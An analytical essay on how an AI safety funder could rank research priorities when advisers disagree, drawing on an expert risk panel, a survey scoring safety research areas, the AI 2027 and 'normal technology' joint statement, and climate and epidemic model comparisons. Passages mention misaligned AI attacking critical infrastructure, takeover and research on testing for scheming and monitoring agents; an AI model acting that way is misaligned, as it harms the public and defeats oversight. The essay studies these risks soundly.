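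The experts' comments on misalignment show how different their underlying models were. One expert expected AI systems by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned system to carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller amounts of economic and social damage. Others doubted that AI has goals at all. Part of the disagreement on AI welfare came from the questionnaire, whose scale of harms did not include harm to AI systems. The study warns against treating the low ratings for AI welfare as a sign that the issue is unimportant.

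The study doesn't report whether experts who expect catastrophe rank the risks in the same order as those who don't, which a funder would want to know. Its data are public, so others could attempt the comparison if the files link each expert's answers across risks. It would be difficult because the average expert claimed expertise in only about eight risks, and a random pair of experts would have about three in common. Someone who rated only weapons and misalignment would also look more worried than someone who rated only privacy, even if they agreed about everything, so analysts would have to compare each answer with other people's answers about the same risk. The question about the three biggest worries would be easier to use because everyone chose from the full list.

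The study suggests following up with adversarial collaboration, the approach that the Forecasting Research Institute used with sceptical and concerned forecasters.

### Scoring research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about research instead of risks. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI safety and security, and 53 took part. Participants chose the broad categories they knew about, and then scored the areas within them from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed with two statements:

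- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as over 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million in extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The survey multiplies the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

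| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
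| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Only three or four people rated the area in first place. If one more rater had given it a 3 for importance, it would have dropped to joint fourth. The area in sixth place has much better support, because 16 people rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area.

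The survey left 29 areas out of its ranking because fewer than three people had rated them, so their absence shows only that few specialists in those subjects took part. One was testing how well AI can automate AI research, probably the area on the list that bears most directly on takeoff speed. Another was preventing AI from concentrating power, and the Delphi panel considered such concentration one of the most severe risks.

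The definition of tractability also affected the results. Access control, which includes limiting who can reach an AI model and how, would have tied for third on importance alone, but it ranked 44th because raters doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that funders with more money and time consider such areas separately, since a $100 million programme might well succeed where a small one wouldn't.

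### Averages that hide a split

Of the 76 areas in the survey, raters disagreed most about building AI systems with designs that allow people to verify their safety. The area ranked 45th, with an average importance of 3.92, but raters were divided rather than mostly agreeing that it was fairly useful. Only two sets of scores from its 12 raters could produce the published average and variance. In either set, seven or eight people gave it a 5, three or four gave it a 1 or a 2, and nobody gave it a 3.

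Raters were similarly divided on the area's tractability, with five giving it a 5 and four giving it a 1 or a 2. A score of 5 on both questions would put it above the average of every area in the survey, and a 2 on both would put it below them all. Its middling rank therefore describes neither group's view well. A funder who saw only the ranking would pass over the area, unaware that more than half of its raters thought it extremely important.

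Averaging scores can also rank a compromise first. Suppose one camp scores alignment research 5, security 4 and work on false information 1, and another scores them 1, 4 and 5. Security has the highest average, although both camps rank it second. A funder might be happy with that result, but it would be wrong to report that both camps consider security the top priority.

Raters agreed much more about testing and monitoring. The five areas with the least disagreement, which included monitoring AI agents and finding hidden abilities, were all in the top 15. This is some evidence of a shared priority, but the people who rated an area were often specialists in it. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether people favoured their own work. The survey also did not require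 anyone to decide whether testing deserved money more than a field they knew less about.

The Delphi panel has a similar weakness. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, describes a broad membership, including academics, policymakers, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. But experts could nominate themselves, and all members had to have worked or published on AI risk, which people who think the subject is overblown are less likely to have done. The study acknowledges that its members may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

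### What two opposing camps wrote together

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of shared views with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the five together and wrote the first draft.

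The idea came from a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Some of the authors spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They describe their views of the long run as wildly different.

| Subject | What both camps accept | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
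| AI that matches top people at nearly everything | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors' medians are 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Automated AI research | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether automation leads to rapid gains or runs into real-world bottlenecks |
| Standard tests of AI ability | AI will soon match or beat experts on most of them | How much this reveals about AI's usefulness in real jobs |
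| Everyday reliability | AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Whether developers fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, needs research, and shouldn't be the only defence | Whether other ways of controlling AI would still work on much more capable systems |

The central disagreement is about automated research, which in this report's terms is a disagreement about takeoff speed. CSET's report on the workshop describes the same split, between experts who expect automation to bring rapid acceleration and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs real-world feedback to become as capable as people, which would limit the pace of progress however good its design became. They have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement,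 so the question is a crux for them.

Both camps support alignment research, but their reasons depend on this crux. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but expect other controls to manage much of the danger. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about today's weaker systems, but they consider solving alignment extremely important for AI that surpasses people, because they expect the other controls to fail. Given a fixed budget, the two camps could allocate very different shares to alignment.

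Both camps support several measures without first settling how fast AI will improve:

- requiring leading developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe
- having independent auditors test systems during and after training
- protecting whistleblowers and independent safety researchers
- building enough technical expertise in government to follow the industry and notice a secret burst of progress
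- keeping current AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure or weapons on their own.

Both camps would support these measures whatever the answer to the question that divides them, so knowing the answer would do little to help decide whether to adopt them. It would matter more for deciding how much to spend on alignment or whether to slow AI development.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) assesses the employees' case and proposes 23 "low-regret" policies, which should be worthwhile even if the forecasts behind them are wrong.

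The joint statement gives no order of importance, and the five people willing to write it together may not represent everyone who shares their views. Both camps could also be wrong where they agree, for example in expecting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

One reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each camp's mind. The statement doesn't answer this, but its authors say they are developing measurements that could show early which of the two futures is more likely.

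### What a funder can learn from panels

The most severe risks are not necessarily the ones most worth researching. If experts were all sure that AI will make cyberattacks much worse, a funder should probably pay for better defences rather than another estimate of the danger. Experts could also be very unsure about a risk with a lower average score, and learn a great deal from research on it. Experts in the Delphi study estimated how much harm each risk might do, but were not asked what evidence would change their answers or how well particular safeguards would work. Their estimates of expected harm fall when the scenario includes pragmatic efforts, but this could mean either that they think a risk is easy to reduce or that its estimate started higher and had further to fall.

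The research survey is closer to what a funder needs, because its questions are about what a specific sum of money could achieve. But it combines research that would mainly reveal how dangerous AI is, such as predicting which abilities will emerge, with research that would mainly make AI safer, such as access control. Respondents could score access control highly without being uncertain about whether it matters.

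These panels do have advantages over the models. Experts can take part without accepting one another's equations or agreeing on the chance of catastrophe. They can also rank things the models leave out, such as power centralisation, which is neither one of Carlsmith's six premises nor an input to Gan's racing model. A funder with $10 million to spend over two years can find specific projects in O'Brien and colleagues' list, but would still have to work out what to fund after learning that efficiency progress has a Sobol index of 0.45.

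Testing AI for dangerous abilities has unusually broad support. Most of the top-ranked items in the research survey involve it, it addresses one of the Delphi panel's leading risks, and both camps in the joint statement want independent auditors to do it. The question that did most to narrow the gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters was also about such testing. These four sources used very different methods, but many of the people involved read the same papers and have heard the same arguments for testing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

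## Comparisons of many models in climate and epidemic research

Researchers in climate economics and epidemiology have given several independently built models the same inputs and used each to calculate the same quantity. None of the AI comparisons so far has done this. Two climate comparisons ranked uncertain inputs, as the funder would like the two advisers to do, while an epidemic comparison ranked policies.

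### Three inputs in six climate models

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compares six integrated assessment models, which connect the economy, carbon emissions and the climate. One, DICE, treats the world as a single region and has 25 dynamic equations. Another, IGSM, connects a model of many industries in 16 regions to a detailed climate simulation. The modeling teams varied population growth, productivity growth (growth in output per person) and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles).

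Each team started from its own central forecast and moved the inputs up and down by the same steps as the other teams. For population growth, the steps were 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year in each direction. Five values for each of the three inputs made 125 runs per model. Some of the models are too slow to run many thousands of times, so the researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's results. They used the formulas to simulate a million futures, drawing the inputs from the same probability distributions for every model. To check this method, they ran one full model, FUND, a million times. The formula's averages were off by 0.3% and its standard deviations by 1.2%, except for economic damage from warming, where the errors were 7% and 44%.

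On average across the six models, productivity growth mattered most for warming by 2100. Each 1% increase in its standard deviation raised the standard deviation of warming by 0.57%, compared with 0.39% for climate sensitivity and 0.05% for population growth.

The average hides a disagreement. *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2015), an earlier presentation of the work, lists how strongly warming responds to each input in each model. Multiplying each response by the input's standard deviation gives the typical change in warming from that input:

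| Model | Median warming by 2100 | Change from climate sensitivity | Change from productivity growth | Change from population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 3.75°C | 0.87°C | 0.67°C | 0.15°C |
| GCAM | 3.85°C | 0.82°C | 0.59°C | 0.29°C |
| MERGE | 4.19°C | 0.79°C | 0.64°C | 0.13°C |
| WITCH | 3.72°C | 0.66°C | 0.31°C | 0.10°C |
| FUND | 3.63°C | 0.34°C | 0.67°C | 0.13°C |
| IGSM | 3.58°C | 0.33°C | 0.74°C | 0.11°C |

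Climate sensitivity matters most in four models and productivity growth in the other two. The calculation assumes every response is linear. The published average doesn't make that assumption and gives productivity more weight, so the true order could be reversed in DICE or MERGE, where the two inputs are fairly close in importance. The contrast between WITCH and IGSM is much larger, since climate sensitivity matters about twice as much as productivity growth in WITCH and less than half as much in IGSM.

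Yet the median forecasts of warming are all within about 0.6°C of one another. The funder hopes for advisers who disagree about the danger but agree about what to study. These models come closer to the opposite, with similar forecasts but less agreement on which uncertainties matter most.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the teams carried out their instructions. Changing a model's climate sensitivity usually means changing how fast its climate adjusts as well. The organisers noticed this only after the second round of runs, and they let each team decide how to handle it. Some teams matched the behaviour of larger climate models, while others kept their model consistent with historical temperatures. The teams therefore disagreed partly about what "raise the climate sensitivity" meant, which a funder who saw only the two orders might mistake for a disagreement about the climate. The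 weak effect of productivity in WITCH probably also reflects how its team entered the change.

Population growth ranks last in all six models, mainly because demographers are fairly sure about it. A percentage point of population growth affects warming more than a percentage point of productivity growth in four of the models, and almost exactly as much in MERGE. But population growth had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points a year, based on demographers' projections, while productivity growth had one of 1.12 points, based on a survey of 13 economists. Every model used the same two figures, so population could have outranked productivity only in a model where warming responded about five times as strongly to it. The highest ratio was 2.5, in GCAM.

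The models disagreed much more about the social cost of carbon, which is today's value of all future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Only three of the six calculate it, and their medians for 2020 were $18 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND. The standard deviation of the models' averages was 80% of the total standard deviation for this output, compared with 26% for warming. FUND's figure is so low because it uses a different damage function, which is the formula that converts warming into economic harm. Gillingham and colleagues couldn't include the damage function among the inputs because half of the models don't have one. The ranking therefore omits what may be the largest uncertainty about the social cost of carbon.

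### Five causes of carbon emissions

Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues (2017) also compared six models in *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*. Only WITCH, in a version linked to a land-use model, had been in the other study. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are storylines about the world's development that climate researchers use as common scenarios. The teams started from a middle scenario and shifted it towards either a more sustainable world or a poorer, more fragmented one.

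The modeling teams changed five groups of assumptions one at a time, and then changed all but one. Comparing the second set of runs with a run in which all five changed shows how much the remaining group matters once the others have changed. For example, higher income raised emissions by a median of 8% on its own, but by only 5% when efficiency had also improved. The design required 23 scenarios per model, which each team ran with and without a carbon price.

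The table gives the median change in emissions from fossil fuels and industry without a carbon price, with the range across models in brackets:

| Assumption | Towards sustainable world, 2010–2050 | Towards fragmented world, 2010–2050 | Towards fragmented world, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used per unit of output | −10% (−18 to −6) | 9% (2 to 29) | 24% (4 to 44) |
| Income per person | 5% (3 to 8) | −9% (−21 to −3) | −44% (−86 to −35) |
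| Availability of fossil fuels | −2% (−8 to 0) | 4% (0 to 8) | 17% (0 to 21) |
| Low-carbon technology | −2% (−6 to 2) | 2% (0 to 6) | 4% (2 to 11) |
| Population | −1% (−2 to 0) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 1% (−5 to 8) |

Energy use and income had the two largest median effects in all eight combinations of direction, period and carbon price, even though the size of an effect could differ more than tenfold between models, as it did for energy use in the fragmented world. Up to 2050 and without a carbon price, both had larger effects than population in every model. We can't tell from the ranges whether both also had larger effects than fossil fuels in every model, because the effect of fossil fuels was as large as 8% in one model and that of income was as small as 3% in another.

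Energy use and income are the top two uncertainties, but their order depends on the comparison. Energy use ranks first whenever the world becomes more sustainable, while income ties for first or leads when the world becomes more fragmented. A funder could therefore rely on the models to narrow the choice to these two, but not to choose between them.

Marangoni and colleagues used the shortlist to recommend that modellers give priority to energy demand, because it matters a great deal and current models represent it poorly. They also warned that the ranking depends on how much each assumption changes between storylines. Dividing each effect by the size of that change gives a slightly different order, in which fossil fuels and technology matter more.

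### Seventeen epidemic models and four reopening rules

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 research groups with 17 models to advise a typical American county of 100,000 people early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The county had closed its nonessential workplaces and had recorded 180 cases and six deaths by 15 May 2020. The groups projected the next six months under four rules for reopening. Each group supplied a probability distribution for every outcome, and the organisers averaged the distributions with equal weight:

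| Rule for nonessential workplaces | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when new cases fall below 5% of their peak | About 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | About 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen immediately | 48,100 | 0 |

Every model ranked immediate reopening last for limiting infections, though their projected infections varied widely. The models also mostly agreed on how the rules ranked for deaths and peak hospitalisations. The numbers were much less certain. If workplaces stayed closed, the middle half of the combined distribution for deaths ran from 12 to 228. The organisers later found 84 real counties of about this size that had stayed under stay-at-home orders. Their median was 48 deaths, compared with a projected 73. Shea and colleagues found that ranking the rules reliably took fewer models than reliably estimating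 the number of cases or deaths.

The models ranked the rules differently when the goal was to avoid a second outbreak. Even permanent closure left a 71% chance of a second outbreak in the combined projection, so no rule could be much better than the others, and chance could change the ranking in some models. When the organisers reviewed the disagreements, they also found scientific disputes about what the models should include, different methods of fitting the data, and assumptions that some groups would have changed with hindsight.

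The models' agreement about infections is less impressive than it sounds, because the four rules range from strict to lax, and a stricter rule will prevent more infections in almost any model where people infect one another at work. The consistency still surprised the organisers, because nobody knew much about how well the rules would work. A harder test would compare policies with no obvious order, such as closing schools and closing workplaces.

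A ranking also wasn't enough for the county to make its decision. The order for days closed is the exact reverse of the order for infections, so officials had to decide how many more infections they would accept for each extra day of business. The organisers had hoped that the 5% rule would be almost as safe as staying closed. Its second-place ranking is consistent with that hope, but it had nearly twice as many infections as staying closed.

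### What made agreement possible

The epidemic groups first had to agree on what they were measuring. In the first round, their counts of days that workplaces were closed varied widely even for the rule under which workplaces never reopened, because some groups had started counting at the first stay-at-home order and others at the start of the forecast. After one discussion, the figures matched exactly. The organisers kept each group's results anonymous during the discussion so that nobody would defer to a famous team. They also replaced a rule that had set the threshold at 1% of the peak, because cases never fell that far in several models.

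Common inputs also helped, but they limited what the studies could rank. Gillingham and colleagues wanted to include uncertainty about new energy technology but couldn't find one input that was broad enough and worked in all six models. A list of only the questions that every model contains will also be short. Three inputs can be ranked in only six ways, so two matching rankings of them are much weaker evidence of agreement than two matching rankings of 37 forecasting questions.

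Data kept the models close to reality and to one another. Every epidemic modelling group received the same daily figures on cases, deaths, testing and people's movements. Climate modellers can check their models against the historical temperature record, though it is little help in estimating the damage that 4°C of warming would do.

The models also drew on some of the same theory, data and methods. DICE, MERGE and WITCH share a basic theory of economic growth, and DICE and WITCH have similar damage functions. Many climate models use the same population projections. Ten of the 17 epidemic models were compartmental, meaning they divide people into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that the central forecasts of warming match so well partly because teams revised their models after earlier comparisons.

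### Robustness or shared assumptions

If teams build models in different ways and still get the same ranking, that ranking probably doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption. Shea and colleagues looked for such an assumption by checking whether a model's structure or settings predicted its ranking, and found no obvious pattern. They also looked for an uncertainty that would change which rule was best, which they would have made a top research priority, but found no obvious candidate.

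Models can also agree because they share an assumption. Suppose each model has a 70% chance of putting two questions in the right order, and we have no other reason to favour either order. If three independent models agree, the order they give has a 93% chance of being right. If all three took the assumption that determines the order from the same source, the chance stays at 70%, because they provide no more evidence than one model.

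We usually don't know whether the models are independent or all rely on the same assumption. If we think the two cases are equally likely, agreement among three models gives a 76% probability that their ranking is right, and agreement among six gives only 73%. The probability falls because six independent models would all agree only 12% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests a shared assumption. If five agree and one doesn't, the probability rises to 97%, because models that all relied on the same assumption wouldn't have split. Real models share some assumptions and not others, so the effect will be weaker in practice, but a few dissenting models can still make a ranking more believable.

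Shared components and inputs matter only if they affect the part of a model that produces the ranking. Two of the models in Marangoni and colleagues' study are linked to the same land-use model, GLOBIOM. But the study held land-use assumptions fixed and counted only emissions from fossil fuels and industry, so the link probably had little effect on the ranking. The shared population figures in the other climate study did affect the ranking, by putting population last in every model.

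### Which of these conditions AI risk models meet

| AI comparison | Same outcome | Same input ranges | Shared data for calibration | Shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's and Goertzel's numbers | Yes | No | No | One fault tree |
| Carlsmith and his reviewers | Yes | No | No | One argument |
| Sceptical and concerned forecasters | Yes | No | No | No common model, but eight weeks of debate |
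| Timelines and takeoff models | No | No | Some use METR's time horizons | A common equation for how ideas get harder to find |
| Gan's racing model at two risk levels | Yes | Mostly | No | One model |

The AI risk comparisons with a common outcome use either a single model or no formal model. The timelines and takeoff models would be the easiest to compare properly, because their builders could choose one output and agree on ranges for the inputs they share. Such a test need not take long. The median epidemic group spent 64 hours on its part, and the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which grew partly out of this work, later ran 13 rounds of comparisons in just over a year.

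Models of AI catastrophe would be harder to compare. The climate teams could add the same amounts to their own forecasts, but subtracting five percentage points from a 0.1% chance would give a negative probability, so AI modellers would have to multiply the odds by the same factors instead. The epidemic researchers could also check their projections against real counties once the six months were over. AI modellers have no record of AI catastrophes to calibrate against and can check only earlier stages, such as when AI reaches a given level of ability.

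In this respect, the chance of an AI catastrophe is more like the social cost of carbon than like warming. It depends on a last step, from a powerful system to lasting harm. We have little data on that step, and some models leave it out. We should therefore expect differences in model structure to matter more than they did for warming, and a ranking of the inputs that the models share to miss some of the most important questions.

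Giving everyone the same ranges would also hide each adviser's own doubts, and their rankings might then match for the same reason that all six climate models put population last. Running each model twice, first with common ranges and then with the adviser's own, would avoid this problem. Any difference between the rankings in the first run would come from the models, while the second run would show what each adviser most wants to learn.

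## Funding research without a shared model

Nobody has yet compared models of AI catastrophe to see whether they agree on which uncertainties matter most, so a funder has to work with rankings from advisers who use different models or none. If two advisers rank the same question first, the funder can reasonably start with that question. But the funder still has to judge how much to spend, whether research can answer the question, and whether the answer would change any later grant.

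### What agreement on order leaves open

The right budget depends on the level of risk, which the advisers still dispute. Suppose a study would make it possible to remove a tenth of the risk. That is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points for an adviser who puts the risk at 25%, and 0.025 points for one who puts it at 0.25%. The second adviser should be willing to pay about a hundredth as much for the study.

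The size of this dispute depends on which outcome the funder wants to prevent. In the 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters, the two groups' median starting forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. A funder who worries about mass death as well as extinction therefore faces a smaller relative gap.

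The study's scores also assume that everyone learns the answer for certain by a fixed date. Real research may fail, and a question that scores twice as high as another is a worse investment if a study is only a third as likely to answer it. The scores measure the value of an answer, which can be much greater than the value of a grant to look for it. For example, governments and AI companies already test systems for dangerous abilities, so another grant for testing might add little to what people would learn anyway.

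Finally, the answer may not change any grant. One sceptic in the study argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. An adviser who agrees might recommend the same grants whatever the answer.

### Three ways to combine two lists

When the lists differ, the funder needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can decide the result. The table shows each group's median scores from the same study, as a percentage of the most its members could learn. We calculated the last three columns. To scale a group's scores, we divided them by its highest score.

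| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned | Sceptics | Sum of raw scores | Sum of scaled scores | Lower scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows by over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 8.93 | 0.02 | **8.95** | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43 | 0 | 2.43 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous capabilities (one-hour answers) | 1.35 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.93 | **0.15** |
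| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1.58 | **1.05** | 0.05 |

A different question ranks first under each rule. When the raw scores are added, economic growth ranks first, even though the sceptics would learn almost nothing from it. Adding raw scores values a percentage point of learning equally whoever gains it, which suits a funder who wants the most learning in total. But the concerned group's top score is nearly eight times the sceptics', so the sceptics rarely affect the result.

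Scaling gives the groups equal influence by assuming that their favourite questions are equally valuable. This is hard to defend if one group expects to learn little from anything on the list. The result is also fragile, because the question about superforecasters wins by only 1.05 to 1.02, and growth would win if the sceptics' score for it were 0.06 instead of 0.02. Removing growth from the list makes the question about evaluators win, although nobody has changed their mind about either remaining question. This happens because the concerned group's highest score falls to 2.43, which makes its other scaled scores 3.7 times as large. Whoever chooses the questions on the list can therefore influence which one wins.

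The last rule is to score each question by its value to the group that would gain less from it, then choose the question with the highest score. It suits a funder who needs evidence that both sides will take seriously, perhaps because a regulator has to persuade both. It assumes that no gain to one group can make up for even a small loss to the other. The chosen question can also be worth little to one of the groups. The question about evaluators wins with a score of 0.15, so it is worth only 15% as much to the concerned group as that group's favourite question.

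A funder can narrow the list before applying any rule. The growth question may not have an answer until 2070, which is too late to guide grants in the next few years. Four other questions depend on the opinions of superforecasters, alignment researchers or a chosen panel, which a funder can't study directly.

| Questions considered | Sum of raw scores | Sum of scaled scores | Lower scaled score |
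|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | Growth | Superforecasters | Evaluators |
| Without growth | Alignment researchers | Evaluators | Evaluators |
| Without growth or the four opinion questions | Evaluators | Evaluators | Evaluators |

The agreement in the last row is encouraging, but it depends on which answers we use. The sceptics' score for the question about evaluators was only 0.05 in the ten-minute version. With the ten-minute answers, the question about superforecasters ranks first under both scaled rules. If we also remove the opinion questions, the question about evaluators ranks first under both again, but war between major powers ranks first under the raw sum. The case for studying dangerous capabilities is therefore fairly good, but it depends heavily on how 11 sceptics answered one question.

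An event with a low score can still be worth watching for. Rosenberg and colleagues separately list "red flags", unlikely events that would greatly increase people's concern. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The question scores low because the median sceptic gives these disasters only a 0.25% chance. Watching for such events costs little, so a funder can do it without ranking them against research projects.

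### A funder who doesn't know whom to believe

These rules measure what each group would learn, but an undecided funder may learn more than either. Suppose the funder thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right and uses each group's median answers. By our rough calculation, the funder's estimate of the risk starts at about 12%, then rises to 24% if evaluators find dangerous capabilities or falls to 10% if they don't. The concerned group's own forecast would hardly change. The funder's estimate would change more because the concerned group gave the discovery a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%, so a discovery would be a good reason to trust the concerned group more.

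The same reasoning can go badly wrong. Neither group would change its forecast of catastrophe on learning whether the US government requires testing of AI systems by 2030. But the concerned group gave such a requirement an 80% chance, and the sceptics gave it 10%. A funder who used the outcome to decide whom to believe would raise their own forecast of catastrophe from 11% to 19% if testing were required, or lower it to 4% if it weren't. Predicting American regulation correctly doesn't show much about whether AI could kill everyone. The funder should count a prediction only to the extent that it depends on the same reasoning as the forecast of catastrophe.

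### Building a shared model first

Some researchers prefer to start with a model that everyone can use. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander argue that advocates interpret evidence within frameworks their opponents don't share, and that a model gets both sides discussing specific assumptions instead. Their example is a long dispute over 27 oil and gas platforms off southern California.

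The companies' leases required them to remove the platforms completely at the end of their working lives, at a total cost of about $1.09 billion. The main alternative was to cut off each platform 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef, for roughly half the cost. Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015), in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, describe the model they built to compare these and other options. It scores each option from 0 to 100 on eight criteria, including cost, fish production, air pollution and strict compliance with the leases. Users choose how much weight to give each criterion, and the model adds up the weighted scores.

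For the largest platform, the modellers varied each weight from zero to its maximum while holding the others fixed. Only the weight on strict compliance could change the recommendation from partial to complete removal. According to *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (Henrion, 2015), the cost of removal was the largest technical uncertainty, but it affected the comparison less than seven of the eight weights did. A better cost estimate would have removed a lot of uncertainty but probably changed nobody's choice, which a funder would want to know before paying for one.

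According to Martin and colleagues, 20 of the 22 organisations involved eventually backed the same plan, and California made it law in 2010. Henrion and colleagues report a "near consensus" without giving a count. Ocean Science Trust, the sponsor, says legislators changed the bill to reflect some of the study's findings. An oil company and a sport fishing group ran the model themselves. If something similar could happen with AI, advisers might find that they disagree about only one or two assumptions, and the funder would know what to study.

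The main objection is that the California dispute was mostly about values, while the AI dispute is mostly about facts and forecasts. The modellers could use 40 earlier projects to estimate how far removal costs might exceed their budgets, but nobody has comparable records of AI takeovers. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that AI experts can give the same event probabilities of 15% and 80%, and that their arguments often rest on incompatible frameworks. They therefore want to keep several conflicting models and let users decide how much weight each deserves. This would show a funder what follows from each view. But which question ranks first could depend on the weights, and the advisers would probably disagree about them.

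A shared model can also hide a disagreement about facts. Henrion and colleagues used strict compliance, which looks like a pure question of values, partly to stand in for risks they couldn't easily measure, such as long-term pollution from what the companies left behind. Hecht (2010), reviewing the new law, noted that its opponents doubted the environmental benefits. The remaining dissenters also thought that letting companies avoid the full cost of cleaning up would encourage more drilling elsewhere, which none of the eight criteria covered.

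The consensus hasn't yet led to any reefs under the law. In February 2015, Henrion expected work on the first platforms to start within a year. Ten years later, all 27 were still standing. *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation* (Smith and Byrd, 2025) reports that the companies have shown no serious interest in using the law. Smith and Byrd are industry consultants who want the law changed, but legislators had also found it inadequate, and in 2018 they considered a bill that would have substantially revised it, according to the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *SB 588* (2018).

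The companies object to the law's treatment of liability, to a requirement that the first applicant pay to set up the state's reef programme, and to how they must share the savings with the state. Sharing the savings had helped win people over, and the near consensus came after the modellers proposed giving at least 55% of them to ocean conservation. The groups had agreed on a plan, but not on terms under which the companies would carry it out. AI advisers who agreed on a research question could have the same problem if the people who must act on the answer want something else.

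### Paying only for shared priorities

A funder who can't wait for a shared model could fund only research on questions that both groups rank high. The findings would interest both groups, and the funder wouldn't have to decide which group is right or how much weight each deserves. A study would also be less likely to look like a waste of money later, since people with opposing views had wanted it.

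But this gives each group a veto. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing from 17 of the 37 questions, so the rule excludes nearly half the list whatever the concerned group thinks. It also rules out the search for a theoretical solution to alignment, which the concerned group values highly and the sceptics hardly at all. If the concerned group is right, the funder could neglect some of the most valuable research because the sceptics see no point in it. And advisers who agree may have got their priorities from the same sources.

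### Paying for each side's first choice

The 2023 study gives some support to the opposite policy, which is to fund each group's top question. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one group's main uncertainties would often do nothing to persuade the other. A single project may therefore not serve both. A funder who pays for both questions will have supported research that is important to whichever group turns out to be right, even if the other group ignores the result.

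It is hard to decide who counts as a group and how much money each group should get. An equal split could put half the budget into research that the other side considers pointless. There is no obvious place to stop dividing groups, because members of the same group also had different priorities. The argument for giving sceptics their own project would also support giving one to each kind of sceptic.

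In this study, the two policies might lead to the same grant. War between major powers is hardly a subject for AI research. If the funder excludes it, along with growth and the four opinion questions, the question about evaluators ranks first for both groups by share of the maximum, at least with the one-hour answers. We chose these exclusions after seeing the scores, so this is weaker evidence than if the funder had chosen them in advance. Still, it would be reasonable to start with a small grant for testing dangerous capabilities and keep some money for questions that only one group values. Theoretical work on alignment would be a good candidate for that money because the concerned group thinks it could matter a great deal.

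### What funders do now

No AI safety funder is publicly known to choose research by comparing rankings from rival risk models. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 study, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. That doesn't show that it used the rankings to make grants.

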